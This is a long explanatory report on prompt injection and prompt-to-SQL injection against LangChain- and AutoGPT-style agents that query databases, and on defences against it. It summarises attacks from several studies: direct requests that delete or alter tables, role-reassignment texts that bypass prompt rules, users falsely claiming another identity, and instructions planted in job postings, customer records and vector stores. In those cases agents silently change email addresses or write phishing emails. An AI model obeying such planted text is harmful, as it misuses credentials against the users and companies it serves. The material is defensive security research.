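# Security risks of language-model agents that call internal APIs and databases: evidence from LangChain and AutoGPT

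## How agent frameworks connect a model to APIs and databases

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order, send an email or delete a file on its own. An agent framework is ordinary software that connects the model to other programs that can do these things, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Two of the best known are LangChain, which appeared in October 2022, and AutoGPT, which followed in March 2023. Developers use these frameworks to build agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until a task is done.

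Agent frameworks mostly connect models to APIs and databases. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A company's internal APIs might look up an invoice or issue a refund, and normally only the company's own software can reach them. A database keeps records in tables, and programs query many databases in a language called SQL. Both usually require credentials, such as a password or a secret key, so an agent needs its own credentials or its user's. This creates a security risk because anyone who can influence what the model writes may also be able to influence how those credentials are used.

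### The tool-calling loop

A developer building an agent starts by giving it tools. A tool is a function with a name, a list of arguments and a description in plain English. The framework sends the names and descriptions to the model, which has no other information about which functions exist. A description can also include instructions for the model. For example, LangChain's *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data*, a tutorial for versions before 1.0, includes a tool for running database queries. According to the tool's description, it takes a correct SQL query and returns either a result or an error message, and after an error the model should rewrite the query and try again.

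When a question arrives, the framework sends the model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the question itself. If the model replies in plain text, the loop ends. Otherwise it produces a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. The first LangChain agents, from December 2022, had the model write the tool call in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and then parsed the reply to find which tool the model had named. OpenAI and other providers later built tool calling into their APIs, and LangChain switched to that method.

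A tool call is only text, and it has no effect until the framework reads it, finds the function with that name and runs it. The function acts with whatever rights the developer gave it. The framework then appends the function's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either makes another tool call or gives its final answer. The text the model receives on each round, called its context, grows as the loop runs, and by the end it may consist mostly of material that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

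### The five best-paid jobs in London

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a small job marketplace to study attacks on such applications. One table in its database holds job postings, with titles, salaries and locations, and another holds registered users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. Visitors ask a chatbot questions, and one sample question is a request for the five highest-paying jobs in London.

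In one version of the application the question goes to LangChain's SQL chain, a component that follows a fixed sequence. LangChain first fills in a template. The template casts the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, the database software in use, with instructions to request only the columns it needs and only the tables on a list. It also lays out four labelled fields, for the question, the SQL query, the query's result and the answer. LangChain inserts the visitor's question, a description of the tables (the schema) and a cap on the number of rows, and sends all this to the model. The model continues the text from the query label. For the London question, a suitable continuation would look something like this:

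`SELECT "title", "company", "salary" FROM "job_postings" WHERE "location" = 'London' ORDER BY "salary" DESC LIMIT 5`

LangChain extracts the query from the reply and runs it on the database. It then adds the five rows to the prompt under the result label and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model fills in the answer field in ordinary English, and LangChain returns that answer to the visitor.

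The whole exchange takes two requests to the model and one to the database. The database receives a valid query over a connection that it accepts. It has no information about the visitor, and it cannot distinguish a query that the developer intended from one that the visitor manipulated the model into writing. In the job marketplace, that connection had permission to reach every table and run any type of SQL statement.

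### From one query to many

The chain is predictable but rigid. LangChain acknowledges that the chain runs a query for any input, even "hello", and fails on questions that need a second query. LangChain's SQL agent removes both limits by giving the model access to the database through a set of tools and letting it decide the order in which to use them.

The tutorial shows a complete run in which the model uses a sample database for a digital media store to find which country's customers spent the most. The model first called a tool that lists the tables and got eleven names back. It then retrieved the schema of the customer and invoice tables, submitted a draft query to a checking tool (itself another call to a language model) and ran the query. The database returned a single row, the USA with 523.06, and the model turned this into a sentence. The run took four tool calls to answer a fairly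 easy question. If the query had failed, the model would have received the error message and could have tried again.

In this run, the schema tool returned the structure of the two tables and three sample rows from each. The customer rows contained names, street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, none of which the question required. This data entered the model's context because the tool normally returns sample rows with the schema. Any text a stranger had written in those rows would have entered the context too.

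In the tutorial's example, only the agent's system prompt forbids statements that change the database. The query tool would pass on a DELETE statement just as it does a SELECT, so the ban holds only as long as the model follows the prompt.

LangChain has changed considerably since Pedro and colleagues tested it. Version 1.0, released in October 2025, replaced all the older chains and agents with a single kind of agent, though the old components remain available in a separate package for people who do not want to upgrade. Developers now call a function named create_agent, which LangChain describes as a minimal "harness", meaning the prompt, the tools and any extra code around the model's loop. It is built on LangGraph, a library for developers who want to fix the order of steps themselves. Deep Agents, built on top of create_agent, adds ready-made features such as a virtual file system and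 the ability to start subordinate agents. The fixed SQL chain is now a legacy component, but LangChain's current SQL tutorial still follows the same loop, in eight steps from fetching the tables to composing an answer.

LangChain is also a sizeable business. In *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, Dina (2026) reported in November that the company counts more than 7,000 organisations using LangSmith, its platform for running, testing and governing agents. Harrison Chase, LangChain's co-founder and chief executive, said, "The agent's behavior is the hard part to control."

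### AutoGPT, from command list to blocks

AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released a few weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4 model came out, was a finished program that a person could install and set to work on a goal, whereas LangChain gave programmers parts to build with. AutoGPT's *Introduction* describes letting a model decide what to do "over and over" and feeding the results of its actions back into the prompt. This is the same tool-calling loop, with a vaguer goal and a wider choice of tools. The user named the agent and gave it a role and some objectives. The program combined these with a list of commands, such as browsing the web, handling files and running Python code, and the model picked a command on each round.

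AutoGPT's main safeguard was that the user had to authorise every action before the program carried it out. A setting called continuous mode removed that step. The user guide advises against this mode and warns that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally allow. The program also prevented the agent from reading or writing files outside its workspace folder. Users could switch this restriction off, but the project recommends doing so only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Users could also disable commands by name, including the ones that run Python.

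In September 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) announced a product quite different from the 2023 program. AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide* describes a visual editor in which the user connects blocks on a canvas, each of which performs one action. Input blocks define what the agent needs, action blocks generate text or call an API, and output blocks deliver the result. The user decides in advance where each block's output can go, whereas in the 2023 program the model chose the sequence as it ran. Trigger blocks start an agent when an outside event occurs, so a run can begin with nobody watching. The original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic, but its maintainers state that they will not update the outside software it depends on or fix problems.

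### Whose credentials, and who checks them

Every tool runs with the permissions of some account or environment. The original AutoGPT ran on its user's computer, so its commands had the permissions of that user's account, or of the container if the user ran it in one. Blocks on the newer platform connect to the user's accounts at services such as Google and GitHub. AutoGPT's *Integrations & Credentials* lists three ways to connect: an API key, a username and password, or an OAuth connection, in which the service issues the program a token so the user doesn't have to share a password. A LangChain application with an SQL tool commonly uses a single database account of its own for all visitors.

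Conventional websites have long used a shared database account and relied on the application's code to check permissions. On the job marketplace's profile page, for example, the code looks up who has logged in and runs a query, written beforehand by a programmer, for that person's record. The visitor supplies at most a value or two and never writes the query. When a model writes the query instead, that check is lost, and the developer has to rebuild it in the database, inside the tool, or in a layer between the tool and the model. A line in the system prompt telling the model to return only the current visitor's records does not replace the check, because it is only a request to the model and is never sent to the database.

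### Instructions and data share one channel

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains why such requests are unreliable. A conversation with a model is one long document to which the user, the framework and the tools keep adding text, and the model produces whatever best continues it. The document contains both the developer's rules and the content of every web page or database row that a tool has returned. A framework can add a notice that such content is for information only, but the notice is also just text in the document, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

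In a classic SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, and a badly written program pastes it into a query. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models offer no comparable guarantee. In the SQL chain, the visitor's question and the developer's rules are in the same prompt, which the model turns into a command.

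Security researchers call the resulting attack prompt injection, and it comes in two forms. In direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into the agent's own input to make it depart from its task, as a visitor to the job marketplace could do in the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in data that the agent later reads, such as a web page or a job posting. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in an early paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They argued that once an application retrieves outside content, an attacker no longer needs access to its chat window and can instead leave instructions in text the application will retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built themselves.

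Direct and indirect injections call for different defences. If an agent has only its user's rights, the user gains very little from a direct injection, since they could do the same things without the agent. This restriction does much less against an indirect injection, where the user is the victim. The user asks an innocent question and has a right to the data, but the agent uses the user's rights on behalf of an attacker.

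### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks certain access rights induces a program that has them to use them. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user without access to those records gave their file name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote them. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission.

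An agent with a database connection is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, but the problem is harder to fix. The compiler took a file name in a known place, so its programmers could see exactly which input had caused it to misuse which right. An agent accepts any text as input, and nobody has a complete list of the text that would cause it to misuse its access.

The principle of least privilege, which the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer set out in the 1970s, holds that a program should have only the rights its job requires. *Agentic AI and Security* applies it to access tokens, preferring read-only ones, and to the division of work. For example, a developer who needs advice from public forums can run that search in a separate session with no access to the company's code, read the findings, and only then give them to an agent that can edit the code. Least privilege limits what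 an attacker can get from a successful prompt injection, but does not prevent the injection itself. It is also harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because people use agents for tasks whose steps they have not worked out beforehand. Developers therefore have to guess which rights such a task will need, which gives them a reason to grant more than it may need.

### Willison's three conditions

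*Agentic AI and Security* describes the programmer Simon Willison's simpler test for when an agent is in danger of leaking data. The danger arises when the agent has access to sensitive data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the sensitive data out. Removing any one of these conditions makes the theft much harder.

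The article's example involves Jira, a program in which companies track their internal tasks. One company's Jira automatically received support tickets from the public. An attacker could submit a ticket with instructions to search for login tokens and post them as a comment that the public could read. An employee who merely asked a model to go through the tickets would trigger the attack. Accepting public tickets, giving the model access to internal data, and allowing it to post public comments were each reasonable, but quite possibly nobody had ever considered all three together. The model's ability to send data out is especially easy to overlook. Almost any web access is enough, since even a request for an image can carry data to the server that hosts it.

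The test has limits when the agent is connected to a database. It concerns theft, but an agent with write access can also delete or falsify records without sending anything out. In a direct injection, the attacker is already in the conversation and can receive data through the chatbot's ordinary replies. Even if a developer cut the job marketplace's chatbot off from the internet entirely, it could still disclose the contents of the users table to anyone who asked.

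### What LangChain asks of developers

LangChain's security policy makes developers responsible for the security of the applications they build with its software. It advises them to limit permissions to what the application needs, for example through read-only credentials, containers and control over outgoing requests, and to combine several defences because no single one is perfect. Its most demanding advice is to assume that a model may use any credentials in any way those credentials permit. If a database account can delete data, the developer should expect that the model may delete data, even if the prompt forbids it. On this view, the ban on changes in the older SQL tutorial offers little protection, and what the model can do depends on the database account's permissions.

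The tutorials carry similar warnings. In the current one, LangChain warns that its database tools are for demonstration only and that narrow permissions will "mitigate, though not eliminate" the risks. It also shows how to make the agent pause until a person approves a query. This helps if the person can read SQL and has time to check the query, but the operator of a public chatbot can hardly rely on that.

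For databases, the policy recommends credentials that cover only the necessary tables and are preferably read-only. This works well for the London question in the job marketplace. An account that can only read the job postings could still find the five best-paid jobs, but it could not delete anything or read the users table. If the chatbot must also tell visitors what email address it has on file for them, the account needs to read the users table, and read-only access to that table covers everyone's address. Something has to restrict each visitor to their own row. In all three of the policy's examples the harmful request comes from the user, and none explains how to do this.

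## A LangChain assistant with full database rights

The job marketplace's chatbot has a database connection that can read every table and run any statement. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, the 2023 preprint of the study by Pedro, Castro and colleagues, calls this arrangement naive. The researchers chose it because, with no limits in the database, the language model was the only safeguard, and they could see how well it worked. The final version, which Pedro and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, added tests on existing applications and reworked the defences.

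Both versions concern prompt-to-SQL injection, in which someone uses ordinary language to make a model write a database query they have no right to run. All the models in both versions date from 2023. Tests on newer models, described later in this section, gave quite different success rates.

### An attacker with a web browser

The attacker in the study wants either to read other people's private data or to add, change or delete records without permission. They have no special access, only a web browser in which they can type into the chat window and fill in the site's ordinary forms, including the one for posting a job. They have not seen the application's source code and do not know which tables the database contains. Not knowing the tables was a small obstacle, because neither LangChain nor its competitor LlamaIndex did anything to stop the model from describing the database to a visitor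 who asked.

The main tests used LangChain 0.1.0, PostgreSQL 14 and a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Pedro and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The replies still varied slightly, so they ran each attack 20 times. In the preprint, they used an older LangChain and 30 runs and found the same rates. They also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, whose code for writing SQL is very similar.

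| Effect of the attack | Rules added to the prompt | Where the attacker writes | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the users table | No | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Changes another user's record | No | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Lists the whole users table | No | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Deletes a table despite a ban on changes | Yes | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Reads another user's data despite a ban | Yes | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
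| Makes the chatbot deny that there are any jobs | Yes | Job posting | 100% | 60% |
| Replaces another user's email address | Yes | Job posting | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks were plain requests to delete, change or list records. LangChain's standard template contained no rule about what a visitor may do, so the model turned the requests into SQL, and LangChain ran it.

Pedro and colleagues refined their texts until they worked, picked seven representative attacks, and then measured how often each one worked again. A rate of 100% therefore means that an attacker who has found a working text can rely on it. First attempts can still fail, as some of theirs did.

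### Why rules in the prompt failed

The obvious fix is to add the missing rules, so the researchers first told the model never to write a statement that changes the database. The model then refused a crude request from the attacker to disregard its instructions and delete the users table. But the rule failed against a longer text that gave the model a new role as a database assistant with permission to run anything. In the preprint, this text also imitated the template's labelled fields to make it seem that the same statement had already run successfully once, and the model continued the pattern.

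The second rule was about reading data. The researchers changed LangChain to insert the logged-in visitor's ID number into the prompt, and they told the model to return only that person's records. In an example from the preprint, a visitor with ID 1 asked for user 2's email address, and the model wrote a query for a record whose ID was both 1 and 2. No such record can exist, so the database returned nothing. But when the visitor claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition that the ID be 1 and fetched the address.

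The application had reliably identified the visitor, but the prompt contained both that identity and the visitor's contradictory claim, so the outcome depended on which one the model followed.

Pedro and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts, such as ones that include sample attacks, may be more secure than their fairly simple ones. But they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

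Rules in the prompt also fail when nobody is attacking. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, took three standard collections of database questions and had a language model invent plausible job roles for each database, with a list of the columns each role may use. The models under test received a question and the role's permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the simplest collection and 17.8% on the hardest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 4.9% to 13.3%, and a small Snowflake model trained specially to write SQL ranged from 49% to 82%. Sometimes a model followed the rules correctly in its reasoning and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

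No one asking these questions was trying to deceive the model. Fei and colleagues hold that the database should keep enforcing permissions. A model that considers permissions is still useful because it can refuse early or find a permitted alternative, where the database would only return an error.

### One query or many

In the last two attacks in the table, the attacker writes a job posting, and the harm comes later, when someone else asks the chatbot about jobs. The milder attack made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no job postings. It worked every time on the SQL chain but in only 60% of runs on the SQL agent. In the other runs, the agent either left the planted posting out of its answer or listed it with the rest.

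The chain was easier to fool than the agent, but fooling it achieved less. When the chain's model reads the planted text in the result of its single query, it has only the answer left to write, so the attacker can falsify that answer but cannot reach the database again. An agent reads the same posting partway through its loop and can still run more queries.

The second attack exploited this. When a visitor asked the agent to describe the job postings, the agent retrieved the planted one and changed another user's email address to the attacker's. It then queried the postings again and answered the visitor's question without mentioning the planted posting. The attack worked in all 20 runs. With the email address changed, the attacker could take over the victim's account through password recovery.

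Every attack on the chain also worked on the agent, at least some of the time. A developer who needs only one query per question therefore has good reason to prefer the chain, or another design with a fixed number of steps.

### Seven models from 2023

Pedro and colleagues repeated the four attacks on restricted prompts with seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, and three other models with openly available weights (Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu). They first checked whether each model could run a chatbot. Guanaco and Tulu failed with the agent because they called tools that did not exist or wrote queries in the wrong field, so the researchers tested them only with the chain. Even with the chain, Tulu was too erratic to test one of the attacks.

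All four attacks worked on the other five models, with two partial exceptions. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address, but then either revealed this in the answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions, and saw no sign that the models had detected an attack. Being worse at following instructions made the weaker models slightly safer in this respect.

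GPT-4 was the most resistant model, and only more elaborate texts worked against it. In the preprint, the researchers could not get the email attack to work on GPT-4, but by the final version they could. A low success rate, including the recent ones below, may therefore mean only that testers have not yet found the right wording.

### Five applications in containers

A chatbot that researchers build to attack may be an easier target than software that other people use. Pedro and colleagues therefore searched GitHub and chose five of the more popular applications for querying a database in ordinary language. Two used LangChain, one used LlamaIndex, one used a modified version of LangChain's agent, and one used its own code. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not attack any live service. They ran each application on their own machines in a separate Docker container, which isolates a program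 from the rest of the computer, and recorded the prompts, replies and intermediate steps.

The researchers hired two outside security analysts, who practised on the job marketplace and then had at most three hours for each application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack type. The exception was a multi-step attack on an application running on GPT-3.5. The application sometimes crashed for unrelated reasons, but the attack never worked even when it did not crash.

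Some of the attacks were not possible on some of the applications. Dataherald's own code blocks every statement that would change the database, so the analysts could manipulate its answers but could not alter any records. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, which rules out the multi-step attack. Neither protection depends on what the model does. The attack on the rule about other people's records did not apply to any of the five applications, because none had such a rule.

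The researchers also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to write attacks automatically, using texts written to attack the job marketplace. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 combinations, with up to 40 attempts at each. It succeeded in nine of the 11 that used GPT-3.5 but only two of the 12 that used GPT-4. The model was much less successful than the analysts, and it did worst on the indirect attacks, which are more complex. The researchers reported the flaws to the applications' developers but had received no response when they published.

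### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date. The closest tests on models from 2025 and 2026 were designed differently from the original, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of what has changed.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier study imposed no access controls, an obvious safeguard that would have prevented many of its attacks. They built an SQL agent with access controls and gave it a database containing a public table of employees and a private table of their social security numbers. When an ordinary employee used the agent, it could not read the private table or even find out that it existed, so attacking it through the chat was pointless. The attacker instead planted text in the public table that was meant to make the agent copy the private numbers there when a colleague with higher privileges asked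 a routine question.

When the attacker did not know how the tables were structured, the attack worked on GPT-4.1 mini about once in 12 to 42 questions, depending on the size of the database, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash about once in 23 to 39. It worked on GPT-4.1 only once in roughly 170 to 250 questions. On o4-mini, it worked about once in 250 questions on the two smaller databases and never on the largest. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 alone, but it occasionally worked when another agent passed the questions on to that model. Naik and colleagues calculate that even at one success in 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days.

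Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, found much higher rates on still newer models. They planted SQL in data that DB-GPT, an open-source analysis agent, would read, using 25 variants spread over five databases. The planted SQL had some unauthorised effect in 48% of attempts with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% each with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Planting false claims about the user's identity or access rights, which resembles the trick of posing as user 2, worked less often. It never worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked in 4% to 24% of attempts with the other three models. The researchers also tested two commercial services in May 2026. Planted SQL worked in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery but never on Databricks, whose agent often cited the security policy it had to follow.

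Each of these percentages is based on only 25 attempts. Part of the gap between them probably comes from how the two studies define success. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, while Naik and colleagues counted only attacks that delivered the actual private data.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) studied a different kind of attack and also found that susceptibility varied a great deal among the seven models they tested. There has been real progress since GPT-3.5, which carried out the 2023 attacks almost every time. But an attack that works one time in four, or even one time in 250, succeeds far too often if the model is all that protects the database.

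### Rewriting and checking the query

Pedro and colleagues built their defences on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model. Their LangShield is a set of extensions to LangChain that lets developers run their own code before LangChain builds the prompt, after the model writes a query, and after the database returns the result.

One of these defences, query rewriting, deals with the problem that LangChain's security policy leaves open, which is how to restrict each visitor to their own row of a table that the chatbot needs to read. Suppose the visitor with ID 5 gets the model to request everyone's email address:

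`SELECT email FROM users`

Before the query reaches the database, LangShield looks for any tables that the developer has listed as sensitive. It finds the users table and puts a smaller query in its place:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The database evaluates the inner query first, which produces a temporary table containing only the row for user 5. (The last two words name this table.) The outer query, which the attacker wanted, then runs on that table and returns only the visitor's own address.

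The application supplies the number 5, so it makes no difference who the visitor claims to be. A visitor who poses as user 2 may still trick the model into requesting user 2's address, but the query will then search a table that doesn't include user 2. In the tests, rewriting stopped both attacks that read other people's data and added an average of 1.87 milliseconds per query.

Query rewriting requires the developer to list every sensitive table with the right condition, and any table they forget is unprotected. The rewriting code must also recognise every way a query can refer to a table. Rewriting doesn't filter out text planted in a job posting, because every visitor is allowed to read the postings.

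Query checking is simpler. LangShield parses the model's query and lets it through only if it is a SELECT statement, which reads data without changing it. The check took 0.7 milliseconds on average, although the preprint gives that figure for a different defence, preloading. The check stopped all the attacks that deleted or altered records, including the multi-step attack on the email address. A chatbot that has to change some records, such as one that lets visitors update their own phone numbers, needs a more finely tuned filter.

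Together, rewriting and checking stopped six of the seven attacks and added less than three milliseconds. Both are ordinary code and work equally well with GPT-3.5 or a much better model.

An even stricter option is to have a programmer write all the SQL queries beforehand, so that the model only supplies the values. Pedro and colleagues put this first in their advice to developers, and the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) still recommends such parameterised queries, together with read-only execution and checks on the model's output. This makes the assistant less flexible. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), which treats prompt injection as a problem of controlling where data may flow, objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is easy for a question about the five best-paid jobs in London, since the query needs only a city and a number,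 but a visitor with a question that no programmer foresaw would get no answer.

### Preloading, and keeping results from the model

With preloading, the application fetches the visitor's own data before the conversation starts and puts it in the prompt. If the visitor asks which email address the site has on file, the model can answer from the prompt without a query. In the tests, preloading prevented the same two reading attacks as rewriting did.

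Preloading protects less if the chatbot can still query the users table, because the model may do so anyway. To be safe, the developer would also have to remove the chatbot's access to that table, which is possible because the chatbot no longer needs it. Preloading suits only small amounts of data, because everything in the prompt makes every request slower and more expensive, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

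*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an SQL agent whose model writes code to fetch and analyse the data but never sees the data. Text planted in a job posting therefore cannot influence the model. The model still receives the user's request, however, and a malicious request could lead it to write harmful code, such as code that sends the data to an outside server. A chatbot of this kind could show the visitor a table of the five London jobs, but it could not read the postings and say which sounded most interesting.

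### A second model as guard

Rewriting and checking queries does not stop the posting that made the chatbot deny there were any jobs, because the query that retrieves it is legitimate. For this case, LangShield has a guard, a second language model with no database access that reads each query's result before the chatbot's model does. If the guard finds what looks like a planted instruction, LangShield stops the run.

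Pedro and colleagues tried three versions of the guard on 60 malicious texts written by the security analysts. GPT-3.5 detected 55% of them when it received only the query results, 88% when it also received the visitor's question, and 100% when it had to write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-4's detection rate fell from 98% to 95% to 93% across the three versions. Rebuff, an existing open-source detector, found about 80% with either model. The third version, using GPT-3.5, raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. On a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts, which included variations written by a language model, it detected 99.55%, missing about five.

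These figures probably overstate how well the guard works. The analysts wrote their texts to attack chatbots that had no guard, and the variations came from those texts. An attacker who knows about the guard would try to write text that works against both models. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks might bypass the guard, and in the preprint they describe it as only a partial measure because it is itself a language model and is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

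The guard is also by far the slowest of the defences. To speed it up, the researchers added a small detection model that reads the results first, and LangShield consults the guard only if the small model finds nothing. This cut the total time for the 60 malicious texts from 147 seconds to 64, or just over a second per text, although Pedro and colleagues give an average of 0.43 seconds. The small model would save little or no time in ordinary use, because nearly all results are harmless and a harmless result normally has to go through both models. The preprint is more informative about ordinary use, because it reports tests of an earlier guard, without the small model, on ten realistic questions about book reviews. That guard added between 0.35 and 0.51 seconds, or 8% to 20% of the chatbot's usual response time, a delay most users would hardly notice.

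In a later design, described in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), the second model inspects the query before it runs. This verifier receives the query, the user's identity and the access policy, lists the tables and columns involved, and decides whether to allow the query. Ordinary code can also make this check. Fei and colleagues used a standard SQL parser to find which columns a query needs and compared them with the role's permissions. The frequent violations they found give little reason to trust a model with the comparison.

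### Database roles

The database can enforce some limits by itself. A role in a database is a named set of permissions that determine whether an account may read, add, change or delete records in each table. In the preprint, Pedro and colleagues proposed that the application keep two connections open. The chatbot uses one with a read-only role, and the rest of the website uses another with full rights. If the model writes a DELETE statement, the database rejects it, whatever the attacker said to the model.

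They tested this on an existing open-source online shop to which they had added a chatbot. The shop's database held about 212,000 books and two million reviews. Without defences, all seven attacks worked there too, including the indirect ones, which were planted in product reviews. The read-only role stopped every attack that changed the database and added almost no delay. These results appear only in the preprint. The final version replaces roles with query checking, because a developer has to set up roles in the database and LangShield extends only the framework. It still advises developers to combine protections in the application with protections in the database.

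PostgreSQL can restrict access to individual rows, although the preprint states that permissions apply only to whole tables, which is true of the roles it tested. Row-level security attaches a condition to a table and applies it to every query, much as rewriting does. The database then needs the identity of the visitor each query is for. A chatbot that uses one shared account does not normally supply this, and Wang and colleagues list such accounts among the main weaknesses of data agents. The application would therefore have to send the visitor's identity with each request, and take it from the login session, where the model cannot alter it.

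Even well-designed permissions leave an agent open to the attack that Naik and colleagues demonstrated. The employee whose question triggered the attack was allowed to see the social security numbers, so the agent was entitled to read them on that employee's behalf, and no limit on reading would have stopped it. A read-only role would have prevented the attack in their simplest test, where the agent had to write the numbers into the public table, but not in their main test, where a second agent could send email.

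## Customer-service assistants that read stored records and documents

A customer-service assistant routinely reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as complaints, delivery notes and uploaded documents, which enters its context alongside the company's own records. Two security companies have built test assistants of this kind. Trend Micro studied how an attacker can influence what the assistant does, and Quarkslab studied what the assistant discloses about how it works.

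### Pandora and its safeguards

Trend Micro built Pandora to look for security flaws in agents. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part I*, by Sean Park, describes Pandora as a program much like ChatGPT that has internet access and can run any code inside a Docker sandbox. For the database tests, Trend Micro used Chinook, a public sample database that represents a digital media store and also appears in LangChain's SQL tutorials. It contains customers' purchases, which each customer may see, and employee records, which no customer should see.

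Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes how the agent answers a question. A language model first classifies the question, using a prompt that contains the database's schema. The agent then follows the steps of LangChain's SQL chain, and in the last step a model summarises the query's result.

The classification prompt and the query-writing prompt both forbid access to the restricted tables, and customers cannot see the classification prompt. Park describes no database permissions that would enforce the same rule. The sandbox limits what Pandora's code can reach, but it does not restrict queries sent over the agent's authorized database connection.

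### Employee records for a customer

In the first test, the attacker had an ordinary customer account and wanted the employee records. Park first got Pandora to reveal the name of the employee table. A direct request for its contents produced an error, but a longer message that misrepresented what this customer was entitled to see bypassed the rules.

This is prompt-to-SQL injection, and the outcome resembles the one in the job marketplace, but Pandora had the rule in two places and it failed in both. Each check relied on a model reading the same customer's message, so whatever misled one could mislead the other. A database role without access to the employee table would have stopped the attack.

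Park presents the attack as a worked example and gives no success rate.

### Instructions in a customer's record

In the second test, the attacker leaves commands for the assistant in a field that a customer fills in, such as feedback or delivery instructions, and never talks to the assistant directly. Later, a customer-service representative asks the assistant to summarise that customer's purchases. The query is harmless and the representative is allowed to see the record, so neither query rewriting nor a read-only account would stop the assistant from reading the commands.

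The model that should summarise the purchases also reads the planted instructions. In Park's example, it instead wrote a phishing email disguised as a security notice from the company's own IT department. Its link showed a legitimate-looking address but led to a malicious site. In the scenario, the assistant can also send email automatically, so the message goes out to the representative's colleagues.

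Park notes that this kind of attack becomes effective when the assistant can take further actions after retrieving the data. The job marketplace's SQL chain took no further actions, so planted text could only falsify its answer. A summary stops being safe once developers connect it to an email account, though they may think of it as the safe last step of the process.

The example shows a model producing the email. Park also warns of stolen passwords, malware and breaches across the company's network, but these are predictions about what would happen if employees clicked the link.

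### How a vector store finds text

A conventional database finds records by an exact condition, such as a customer number. This works poorly for help pages and other documents, because a customer who types "my parcel never came" may need a page titled "Lost deliveries", whose title shares no words with the message.

Many assistants therefore use a vector store. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The store keeps the vectors along with the texts. When a question arrives, the application converts it in the same way and looks for the stored vectors closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

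cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The highest value is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, the question about the parcel might be (0.6, 0.8) and "Lost deliveries" might be (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If a page on gift cards is (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to the question is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the application ignores it. Real vectors contain many more numbers. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which Park gives as an example, produces 1,536 for each text.

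The application then adds the closest texts to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The similarity score depends only on the texts themselves, not on who wrote them or whether they are true.

### Poisoning the store

In Park's third test, the vector store serves as a cache of earlier results that the application can reuse. Each entry has a title and content. When someone submits a title, the service checks the store for a similar one. If it finds one, it returns the stored content. Otherwise, it saves the new entry.

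An attacker can use a feedback form, post or comment to add an entry with an ordinary title and instructions in its content to this store. When another user later asks a question close enough to that title, the service retrieves the entry and gives it to the summarising model. In Park's account, the planted instructions then override the intended summary.

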